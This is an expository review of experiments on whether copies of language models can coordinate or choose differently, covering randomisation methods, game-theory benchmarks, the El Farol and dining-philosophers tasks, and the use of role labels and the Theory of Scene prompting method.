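In the version with equal prizes, the row player has no reason to favour either option, and the models nearly always chose whichever one the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Their choices looked random, with Top chosen about half the time, only because Foster had varied the order of the options, so two copies given the same prompt would have made the same choice almost every time.

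Repeated games can also make models look more random than they are, because models can balance each choice against earlier ones, which they can't do in a one-off divergence game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) reports that 25 models came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies, but these models could see all the earlier rounds. When Foster showed models their own previous choices and told them to give two options equal probability, five of the six got close to an even split, mostly by switching back and forth. Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in only about a quarter of them.

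Many of the models worked out the equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of 68 answers from the versions with larger prizes. In all 16 answers from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the right probabilities and then argued for one option anyway. In one of these answers, the model wrote that the equilibrium meant flipping a coin, but continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

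This makes some sense because both options earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so always choosing one does as well as randomizing. It does worse when the opponent can predict the choice or, in a divergence game, is a copy of the model following the same argument.

### Turning a random string into a choice

Models can get much closer to a fair choice by making it indirectly. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), Misaki and Akiba instruct a model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its answer from the string. Models often do this by adding up the characters' numeric codes, dividing by the number of options and keeping the remainder.

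Suppose a model has to name a letter and writes "k7Qz". The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 26 leaves a remainder of 1, which gives B if 0 stands for A. If the model had written 8 instead of 7, the answer would have been C.

The model still picks some characters more often than others, but this bias matters less as the string gets longer. Suppose an odd total selects one option and an even total selects the other, and each character independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code. With one character, the total is odd 70% of the time. With two it is odd 42% of the time, and with five, 50.5%. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version, which holds as long as most of the characters aren't too heavily biased.

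They tested the method on five models, including an equal choice between rock, paper and scissors. The table shows how far 100 answers were from an even split, averaged over ten repetitions. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Model | Plain instruction | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136.0 | 15.3 |
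| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 7.1 |
| o4-mini | 67.1 | 10.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 104.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 106.3 | 5.0 |

An ordinary random-number program scored 3.4, because fair draws rarely split 100 answers evenly. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 therefore did about as well as the program on this task.

Misaki and Akiba also had a model play 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all the earlier moves, but the model couldn't. With the string method, the model won about as often as it lost, as a perfectly random player would on average. It did worse when simply told to choose randomly, and lost consistently when it could choose freely.

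The method also helps with open questions, which are closer to naming a city. On NoveltyBench, the test of varied answers described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 distinct answers out of eight with the string method, compared with 4.7 when simply asked for diversity. It usually listed candidates and used the string to pick one, much as in the list experiment but with a better source of randomness.

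With this method, models with fewer than about 8 billion weights may get the calculation wrong, and if a model uses only the first character of the string, its biases affect the choice again. Copies of a model also need to write different strings, but at temperature zero, two copies with the same prompt would write the same string and reach the same answer.

Gu and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to invent a seed, the starting number for a random-number program. The models chose some seeds more often than others, and two copies that start from the same seed get the same result. A long string may work better because it combines many small choices, while a seed can be a single familiar number.

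### Getting randomness from outside the model

A developer can avoid these problems by supplying the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a different random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt. In one example, the model had to choose among seven colours and the number was 0.639. The model divided the range into seven equal parts, found that 0.639 was in the fifth, and chose the fifth colour. When choosing among ten digits with this method, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights passed a test of uniformity, while the two smaller ones failed.

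Letting a model run code doesn't reliably make its choices random. The Gemini models wrote reasonable programs to draw a random number, but separate runs kept producing the same results, probably because the system started each program with the same seed. In a divergence game, two copies could therefore both decide to randomise, write correct code and still give the same answer. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Even with time-based seeds, programs that ran at almost the same moment could favour the same numbers.

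Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a new random number on request. One task had no opponent, and the prompt simply stated the probability of each option, from 1% to 99%. In the matching-pennies game, the models could decide whether to use the tool. The table shows the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities in the first task, in percentage points, and how often the models used the tool in the game when the row player's prize was larger:

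| Model | Gap without tool | Gap with tool | Tool use in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (largest prize only) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

Chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, because the others answered more times. So all six randomised about as well as possible when they had the tool and a stated target. In the game, where they had to choose the strategy themselves, several often ignored the tool. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six, even though they had the tool.

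When the prizes were equal, Gemma 4 used the tool 98% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it every time. Every success in a divergence game also earns the same reward, so models might be willing to use such a tool there. Foster didn't test this, and the matching-pennies prompt mentioned that the tool was available.

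## Does the same failure appear in payoff tables and shared-resource tasks?

Cities and letters carry associations that can lead copies of a model to the same answer. A game with abstract actions, such as A and B in a payoff table, removes most of these associations. If copies still choose the same action, their shared ideas about what is obscure can't be the whole explanation. But a model may also fail these tasks for other reasons, such as misreading the table, misunderstanding the rules or planning badly.

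### Payoff tables

In an August 2026 benchmark, Sinishaw and colleagues paired copies of a model in one-off games with two to ten actions. They told each copy that the other was running the same model and asked it to maximise its own reward. They tested two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The score compares the two copies' joint payoff (a) with the equilibrium payoff (N), the best joint payoff in the table (O), and the worst (W).

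score = (a − N) ÷ (O − N) if a is at least N

score = (a − N) ÷ (N − W) if a is below N

A score of 0 therefore equals the equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result and −1 the worst. (N comes from an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and from the worst one if there are several.) For a divergence game that pays 1 for differing and 0 for matching, the scores translate into agreement rates as follows:

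| Score | Copies match, 2 actions | Copies match, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 55% |
| −1 | 100% | 100% |

Divergence was the hardest of the seven scored game types. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average across all scored games with six actions rounds to 1.00, so its copies must almost never have chosen the same action when they had to differ. Larger open models weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

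Each copy wrote down a probability for every action, so it didn't have to choose at random, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. A model could have scored 0 by giving every action the same probability, so difficulty in producing random choices doesn't explain a score below −0.5. The low-scoring models must have concentrated their probability on the same action as their copies.

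Misreading the table is another possible cause. The three Gemma models' above-0 scores in the coordination game are weak evidence that they understood it, because a model that always picks the first action would score 1 in coordination and −1 in divergence without reading anything. Gemma 3 12B's scores of 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game are better evidence, because the actions in those games have different payoffs and the researchers rotated the labels between trials. It could apparently read a table well enough to find an action that was good for both players.

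The same model also scored 0.76 in chicken, a game in which two players get the worst result if both stand firm. This score doesn't necessarily show that the model can diverge, because two copies that both give way make the same choice and still avoid the worst result.

### How copies can beat the equilibrium

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to symmetry. Both copies receive the same information and reason in the same way, and they have no player numbers to break the tie. If that were true of every model, none could beat the equilibrium on average, because two players who use the same probabilities over n actions match at least 1/n of the time.

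But the copies' positions weren't quite identical, because the researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and at least one game depends on the distinction. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to match but each prefers to match on a different action, so a copy has to identify which payoffs are its own. Several open models did very badly at this game, including Gemma 4 e4B, which scored −0.88. Copies would get this result if each chose its own preferred action, because they would then fail to match.

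If the copies knew their player numbers in the divergence game too, they could choose different actions without communicating, with Player 1 taking the first action and Player 2 the second. That would be an intelligent use of the prompt, but it's a different skill from playing well against a copy in an identical position.

The scoring may also overstate how well some models do. The researchers scored each trial and then averaged the scores. Suppose there are ten actions, and each copy picks one at random and gives it 100% probability. The copies differ in 90% of trials, scoring 1, and match in 10%, scoring −1. Their average score is 0.8, even though their average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff. Copies that gave each action a 10% probability would earn the same average payoff but score 0. With n actions, the average score for random picks is 1 − 2/n, so the inflation disappears when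 there are only two actions.

For six actions this gives 0.67, well short of Gemini's near-perfect result. Each game had 12 to 30 trials, and two copies choosing at random among six actions would avoid matching in all 12 trials about one time in nine. The result could therefore be luck, but it seems more likely that Gemini's copies used their player numbers. Researchers could check this by giving both copies the same prompt.

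The label rotation probably didn't help the copies choose differently. If two copies had seen different rotations, a shared habit of picking the first label would have led them to different actions. The very low scores of some open models suggest that both copies usually saw the same rotation.

Other games put four to six agents into two teams, and excluded Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of cost. In one of these games, everyone's payoff fell as more agents used the same resource. With two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 open models scored below 0. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, but they also fell slightly below 0 with three actions. These scores are weaker evidence about symmetry than the two-player scores, because larger groups make the arithmetic harder as well as guessing what others will choose.

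### The El Farol bar problem and the minority game

In the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, people decide independently each week whether to go to the bar, knowing only how many went in earlier weeks. Those who go enjoy the evening if attendance stays below a limit, often 60% of the population. If everyone believes the same forecast, it will be wrong, because if they all expect a quiet bar, they all go and fill it. The minority game is a simpler version with two options, in which the people who choose the less popular option win.

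Both resemble a divergence game with more players, except that several players can choose the same option and still win, and everyone can react to past rounds.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 small versions of the problem, with three or four agents and room for one or two. Each agent gained a point by going when there was enough room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Each agent could see the attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds.

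When the bar had room for two of the four agents, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. Four agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can do worse as a group because they detect the same patterns in the same short history and act on them together.

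The coin toss is a good rule for keeping the bar from overloading, but the agents were instructed to collect as many points as possible for themselves. Suppose each of the other three agents goes with probability p. Going wins if at most one of them goes, and staying away wins only if all three do. The two choices are equally likely to win when p is about 65%, and if all four agents go that often, they overload the bar in 57% of rounds. By this standard, the smaller models went roughly as often as self-interested players should in a single round, and only the larger models went too often.

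The figure for the larger models is also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. An overload here involves at least three of the four agents, so a rate of 72.5% means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from the four-agent runs in a group of 42 whose average is about 21%. Even if the other 23 had never taken part in an overload, the group's average would be higher than that. The two results can't both be right if they describe the same runs. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

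Their personality prompts bear more directly on the wording of instructions. In runs with three agents and room for one, which is exactly a three-player minority game, all three agents got the same personality. Tossing a coin is the equilibrium here and overloads the bar half the time:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
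| Contrarian, likes to do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

Telling the agents to do the opposite of most people did not make them choose differently from one another. Mori and Johnson suggest that after a run of crowded evenings, the contrarian agents expected the others to stay away, so they went. If all three agents reason this way, they all make the same choice.

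However, agents choosing independently could also produce these results. Three agents that each go 64% of the time, independently of one another, overload the bar 70% of the time. The measured correlations between the agents' choices were close to zero, which fits independent choice better than herding, although the measure treats an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated with the others. The contrarian prompt may simply have made the agents go too often.

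The lowest-unique-number game, in which people came close to equilibrium with practice, has a similar conflict between individual and group interests. With three players and three numbers, somebody wins 86% of the time in equilibrium and 89% of the time if everyone picks each number equally often. The equilibrium rate is lower because self-interested players choose 1 more often than is best for the group. A model's score would therefore depend on whether researchers compared it with the equilibrium or with the best result for the group, as in the El Farol problem.

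Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, built a much looser version. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move, remember and send messages to neighbours, but the prompt gave them no task and no reward. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning that it held fewer than 12 agents.

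In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the comfortable limit. When the bar became crowded, the share of agents inside that stayed put at each step fell from 76.5% to 42.4%. In one run, one agent repeatedly left to make room for the others.

These copies came to act differently, but their inputs differed from the start because each had its own position, and each soon had its own memories and conversations too. They could also correct a bad choice by leaving, which a player in a one-off game can't do. The slight overcrowding isn't clearly a failure either, because nobody had asked the agents to avoid it. Many of their messages were about meeting people, which could be a reason to stay in a crowded bar.

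### The dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem comes from computer science, where programs often compete for the same resources. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left first, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to release another, which is called deadlock. Only one philosopher needs to pick up the fork on their right first to prevent this.

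Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave the task to groups of five copies of a model. At each step a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. The table shows how often each model deadlocked over 20 or 30 episodes, compared with agents that acted at random:

| | Deadlock, all act at once | Deadlock, one acts at a time | Meals per step, all act at once |
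|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

When everyone acted at once, all five models deadlocked more often than the random agents, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. The prompt had warned them about deadlock and given each philosopher a name that could distinguish it from the other copies, but most models didn't use the names effectively.

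The deadlock rate doesn't fully describe performance, since GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok produced about 50% more meals than the random agents. The count is also strict, because an episode fails as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though the philosophers could still put their forks down. This can happen at any of up to 30 steps. If the chance were 7% at each step, it would happen in 89% of episodes over 30 steps. A deadlock rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that copies made the same choice 90% of the time.

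The effect of group size supports this reading. Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% with five philosophers to 10% with ten. If the copies had always reached for the same side, they would have deadlocked in the larger group too. Their choices must have varied somewhat, and the more philosophers there are, the less likely it is that every one of them holds exactly one fork.

Symmetry still seems to be an important cause. When the researchers told Gemini's copies to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of always grabbing a fork immediately, none of 20 episodes ended in deadlock. The same prompt explained that deadlock occurs if everyone grabs at once, so better understanding may have helped too. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlock, but a single round made no clear difference, perhaps because the copies announced their plans simultaneously and had no chance to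 revise them. Prompts that asked the copies to predict what their neighbours would do, or assigned them different roles, worked as well or nearly as well.

Claude's failures when the philosophers took turns had a different cause. It often ran out of time, and about 36% of its actions in the failed episodes were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini, which looks more like excessive caution than a collision. Gemini's 0% failure rate isn't much of a success, because at its published rate of 0.057 meals per step, five philosophers would together eat fewer than two meals in 30 steps.

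The researchers pursued this point in a study from June 2026. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, had philosophers take turns in a shuffled order, with five turns each. This table covers groups of five:

| | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
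| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Mistral's copies rarely deadlocked, but they never ate. They still earned an average reward of 0.83, more than Gemini or GPT-5.4, because most of the reward was for avoiding deadlock. In a smaller experiment, a model whose output the software couldn't read got an average reward of 1.0 without taking any usable actions. A low deadlock rate can therefore come from agents that do nothing.

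The failures in this version are also weaker evidence about how well copies guess one another's choices. Each philosopher could see both adjacent forks before acting, so they could have prevented deadlock by picking up a first fork only when both were free. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold one fork, and the last to pick one up would see a neighbour already holding the other and, under this rule, wait. Qwen3-14B could have followed the rule without predicting what the others would do, so its 87% deadlock rate more likely reflects poor planning.

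### Group Binary Search

In Group Binary Search, each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

Two players lose nothing by submitting the same number, so this isn't a divergence game, but players in the same position often need to do different things. Suppose three players can only submit whole numbers and their total is 1 too high. One of them has to lower their number by 1 while the others keep theirs. If all three lower their numbers by 1, the total is 2 too low, and if nobody changes, it stays 1 too high.

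Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared four older models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, with human groups from a 2011 study. Groups ranged from 2 to 17 players and had up to 15 rounds to find each target. The table gives the average number of rounds, with unsolved games counted as 15. The range for models covers groups of copies with and without written reasoning:

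| Group and feedback | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, size of error | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 |

When small groups learned only the direction of the error, the models did better than people. Knowing the size of the error helped people a lot, but it didn't help most of the models much. People also improved over repeated games, while the models showed little or no consistent improvement.

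When a total was 10 too high, human groups lowered it by about 8 on average and the models lowered it by about 14. A group would overshoot if every player tried to correct the whole error alone, because their corrections add up. But an overshoot of 4 is a smaller error than the original 10, so it can't by itself explain why some groups never found the target.

The models' constant switching probably did more damage. People changed their numbers less as they approached the target, particularly in larger groups. In games that revealed the size of the error, 19% of people in the largest groups kept the same number throughout, which left fewer players for the rest to adjust to. No model kept the same number throughout any game, and many of the models' copies changed theirs in every round.

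Copies of a model sometimes submitted identical numbers, as one would expect from players with the same instructions and feedback. Mixing different models in a group made behaviour more varied but didn't improve the results, and neither did mixing temperatures. Different models have different habits, but these differences don't determine which players should move and which should stay.

Factors other than coordination may explain some of the gap. The models had to work with a growing record of earlier games, and asking them for a new number each round may suggest that they should change it. A model can also confuse its own number with the group's total. When the researchers trained another model to switch less, this mistake earned no reward.

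That training rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its previous number when it gave a coherent reason. At first the model switched almost every time, and by the end it almost never did. Groups generally did best with versions from partway through training. This makes sense if identical players have no way to agree on who should move. If each of the three players in the example moves with probability one third, exactly one moves, and the group succeeds, 44% of the time. The group never succeeds if all three always move or always stay.

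## Does predicting the other player help, or do copies need roles?

In Group Binary Search, nobody knew which players should change their numbers and which should keep them. Predicting what the others will do can solve this problem when they think differently, but it may fail when a player faces a copy of itself.

Suppose two copies of a model have to pick up different balls. Both expect the other to take the red ball because it comes first on the list, so both reach for the blue one. They collide, each expects the other to go back to red, and both try green. As with level-k reasoning, thinking further ahead doesn't help them. If they had to pick up the *same* ball, this reasoning would work, because both would predict red and take it.

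Roles let copies choose differently without prediction or chance. If the copies know they are player 1 and player 2, player 1 can take the first ball on the list and player 2 the second. Game theorists call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry because it distinguishes the players without affecting what either can earn. Drivers who meet on a narrow road use one when the second to arrive gives way. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash may have used their player numbers this way in the payoff tables of Sinishaw and colleagues.

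The rule fails if the copies read the list in different orders, or if one of them counts from the end. An open question has no list, but a looser rule is enough. If player 1 names a city north of the equator and player 2 names one south of it, their answers never match.

### How well can agents do without roles?

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for any number of agents. Suppose N agents each choose one of K options, independently and with the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different options is at most

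(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Uniform random choice reaches this limit, because the first agent can choose anything, the second has to avoid one of the K options, the third has to avoid two, and so on. Uneven probabilities do worse. The chance that all the agents differ depends on any two options' probabilities only through their sum and product. Replacing two unequal probabilities with their average keeps the sum the same and increases the product.

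| Agents | Options | Best chance that all differ, without roles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 94.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 41.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 9.4% |

In the last row, four copies each pick one of four jobs at random. The chance that they cover all four is 3/4 × 2/4 × 1/4, so they leave at least one job undone more than nine times in ten. With numbered roles and a shared rule, the chance of success is 100% in every row.

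The limit depends only on the number of agents and options, so no model, shared prompt or temperature can beat it. It stops applying once the agents' probabilities differ. A role label can make them differ, but only if the model uses the label when it chooses.

### Collecting balls together

Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench to see whether models do this. In the main experiments, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B saw the same eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both chose a target at the same time, without exchanging messages. In the Competitive setting, they collided and took nothing if they chose the same target. In the Cooperative setting, they could take a target only by choosing it together. The Mixed setting had targets of both kinds. An episode succeeded only if the copies took all eight targets within ten steps.

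The Competitive setting is a divergence game played several times in a row. The researchers first tried labelling one copy Leader and the other Follower, which distinguished the copies but didn't assign them different balls. At temperature 0, no pair completed a Competitive episode with the balls, with or without the labels. The copies went for the same ball, collided, and then switched to the same alternative.

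The researchers then compared different ways of reasoning, keeping the labels in every prompt. One method, named after theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think), told each copy to compare its past predictions with what the other had done, predict the other's next choice, and respond to that. The table gives the share of successful episodes at temperature 0.7, with 150 episodes per setting:

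| | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the other copy | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

Predicting each other helped the copies when they had to split up but hurt when they had to meet. Two methods that also had the copies infer each other's intentions or test hypotheses about each other averaged only 58.4%.

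The predicting copies' 72.7% is much worse than chance. Two players who picked uniformly at random among the remaining balls would finish a Competitive episode about 98% of the time, because they need only four successful steps and can collide up to six times. Even Theory of Scene, the researchers' own method, barely beat that random rate. It wasted fewer steps, though, about 15% compared with a quarter or more for random players. Its bigger advantage is that it also works in the Cooperative setting, where random players would almost never finish.

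### Why the predictions were wrong

When the copies had to split up, the predictions were right about 34% of the time on the first step and about 30% after that, compared with more than 90% when they had to meet. Yuan and colleagues conclude that predictions are accurate in the situations where agents need them least.

The red ball example suggests why. Identical copies that make the same prediction and respond to it in the same way will always fail when they have to choose differently and always succeed when they have to choose the same answer. The gap therefore doesn't show that the copies understood each other better in the Cooperative setting. If anything, 30% is surprisingly high, and suggests that random draws, labels or different histories often led the two copies to different predictions.

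Seeing each other's past choices didn't make the predictions in the Competitive setting more accurate. A copy that learns from a collision must then predict a partner that has learned the same thing.

### Theory of Scene

Theory of Scene replaces the prediction with a set of questions about the situation. The prompt tells each copy to work through four steps:

1. Describe the current state, such as which balls are left.
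2. Decide whether the roles already divide the work or whether both copies could do the same parts of it.
3. Decide whether each target needs both copies at once, only one of them, or several stages in order.
4. Work out a division of labour for the whole team, and do the part that belongs to one's own role.

Suppose the remaining balls are green, orange, pink and white, and each needs one copy. The Leader puts them in order, gives itself green and gives the Follower orange. The Follower works out the same division and takes orange. If each ball needs both copies, both go to green. Neither has to guess what the other is thinking, though each relies on the other to read the situation the same way.

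With this method, the average success rate rose from 71.1% to 99.6%. That average includes the Cooperative setting, which is easier for copies. In the Competitive setting, which is closest to a divergence game, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 99.3%.

To test how much the labels mattered, the researchers kept the method the same and changed only the labels. These are the results for the Competitive setting:

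| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None, identical prompts | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

Without labels, the method did far worse than random choice would have. It led both copies to the same plan, but nothing specified which copy should do which part. A one-bit label was enough to fix this, although at temperature 0 the label's wording still made some difference.

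Copies can also choose differently when they are shown different inputs. When the researchers reversed the list of targets for one copy, success with plain reasoning rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in the Competitive setting and fell from 96.7% to zero in the Cooperative one. The copies probably still favoured the first target on the list, which was now different for each. With Theory of Scene, success stayed at 99.3% in the Competitive setting and fell only to 93.3% in the Cooperative one. The copies often switched to alphabetical order, which each could work out alone.

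### How strong is the evidence?

Yuan and colleagues built both the method and the benchmark, DivvyBench, which mixes targets the copies should split with targets they should share. The method's prompt includes instructions to look for that distinction, as its third step, and to put the targets in a standard order. The high scores therefore mainly show that a model can apply a good rule it is given, not that it would come up with one.

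Much of the success depends on the third step. Without it, success fell to 83.3% in the Competitive setting and 18.0% in the Mixed one. Adding it to the prediction method raised Competitive success from 72.7% to 91.3%, but lowered Cooperative success from 86.7% to 68.7%. The copies still acted on their predictions, and they didn't always predict the same meeting place.

Tests designed by other researchers provide some independent support. In GovSim, five agents harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. The resource lasted for 85% of the rounds on average when the agents used Theory of Scene and 32% when they used prediction. In Overcooked, where two agents run a kitchen, agents using Theory of Scene produced 1.67 times as much as those using plain reasoning, and agents using prediction produced 1.41 times as much. Adding the second and third steps to the prediction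 method raised its figure to 1.66, so prediction itself did little harm in Overcooked.

The method also worked with three other open models on DivvyBench, with average success of at least 98%. Without it, copies of some models collide much more than copies of others. With plain reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 92.7% of Competitive episodes, compared with 40.7% for the main Qwen model.

### When a prediction helps

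Prediction is more useful when the other player isn't reacting to the same prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. Otherwise, neither earned any.

GPT-4 played with a program that switched between the two options every round, like people who take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When it predicted as an outside observer instead of a player, it was correct from round 3.

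The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. From round 5, GPT-4 started to alternate too, and it matched the program in 80% of rounds. GPT-4 already had the information it needed, and asking for a prediction got it to use that information.

The prediction step also helped GPT-4 play with people. In an experiment with 195 participants, some played against ordinary GPT-4 and others against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In the battle of the sexes, the second group matched their partner more often and earned more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, the step slightly increased cooperation but didn't change the participants' scores.

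The alternating program sticks to its pattern whatever GPT-4 does, so its moves are easy to predict. A copy in a one-off divergence game offers no pattern to learn from, and it may base its own choice on the same prediction. GPT-4's game with the program also rewards matching, so two players who make the same prediction can both be right.

Two copies of the alternating program never match, because each starts with the other's favourite and then switches every round. Two copies of GPT-4 matched in all ten rounds with the prediction step, compared with 60% of rounds without it. But they always chose player 1's favourite, so the prediction step didn't get them to take turns. Each of these figures seems to come from a single game, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so they serve more as illustrations than as evidence about current models.

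### Combining personas with prediction

If copies need to differ before prediction can help, giving them personas might be a way to start. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried this with groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 playing the direction-only version of Group Binary Search, with guesses from 0 to 50. Ten players who always guess the same whole number can't solve most of these games, because their total is always a multiple of ten and can never reach a target like 137.

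Riedl gave 200 groups each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each copy its own persona, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust to complement them.

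The copies' behavior varied more with personas, and still more with the added instruction. The guesses of small subsets of the group reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Riedl interprets this as a sign that the copies were working together. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. A further analysis suggested that the third prompt might have improved results indirectly, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

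Like the Leader label, a persona distinguishes the copies but doesn't determine their choices, since an engineer has no particular reason to guess high or low. The copies can still settle into different habits of guessing over several rounds, but not in a one-off game. Riedl also didn't test the instruction to think about others without assigning personas, so the experiment can't show how prediction affects copies with identical prompts.

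Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, succeeded more often with the second and third prompts than with the first. But Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about how to reconcile its own search with confusing feedback from the group. In preliminary games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, perhaps by keeping the copies from making the same guesses.

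### Copies that rely on an unspoken convention

"Player 1 takes the first item" is a convention, and "player 1 takes the last item" would work just as well. Players who haven't agreed on a convention have to hope they think of the same one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, mainly in games that reward players for understanding each other rather than for choosing differently.

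In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both earn 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal with a light without giving up points, but this works only if she and Bob agree on what the light means. If they are equally likely to agree or disagree, a signal earns nothing on average, so showing him the animal is the better choice.

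Many models signalled anyway. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and noted that there was no inherent reason for "on" to mean the cat or the dog, but decided that it usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that "on" naturally means the dog, because it is an active warning.

Copies of a model might avoid this problem by sharing an idea of what is natural, and Gemini did coordinate with itself. The researchers therefore told other models that their partner was an identical instance. A model with a consistent convention could then have earned the full 10 points, but GPT-5.2 did worse when told this. As Alice, it gave up points to reveal the animal in about 5% of runs, down from about 75%. It turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

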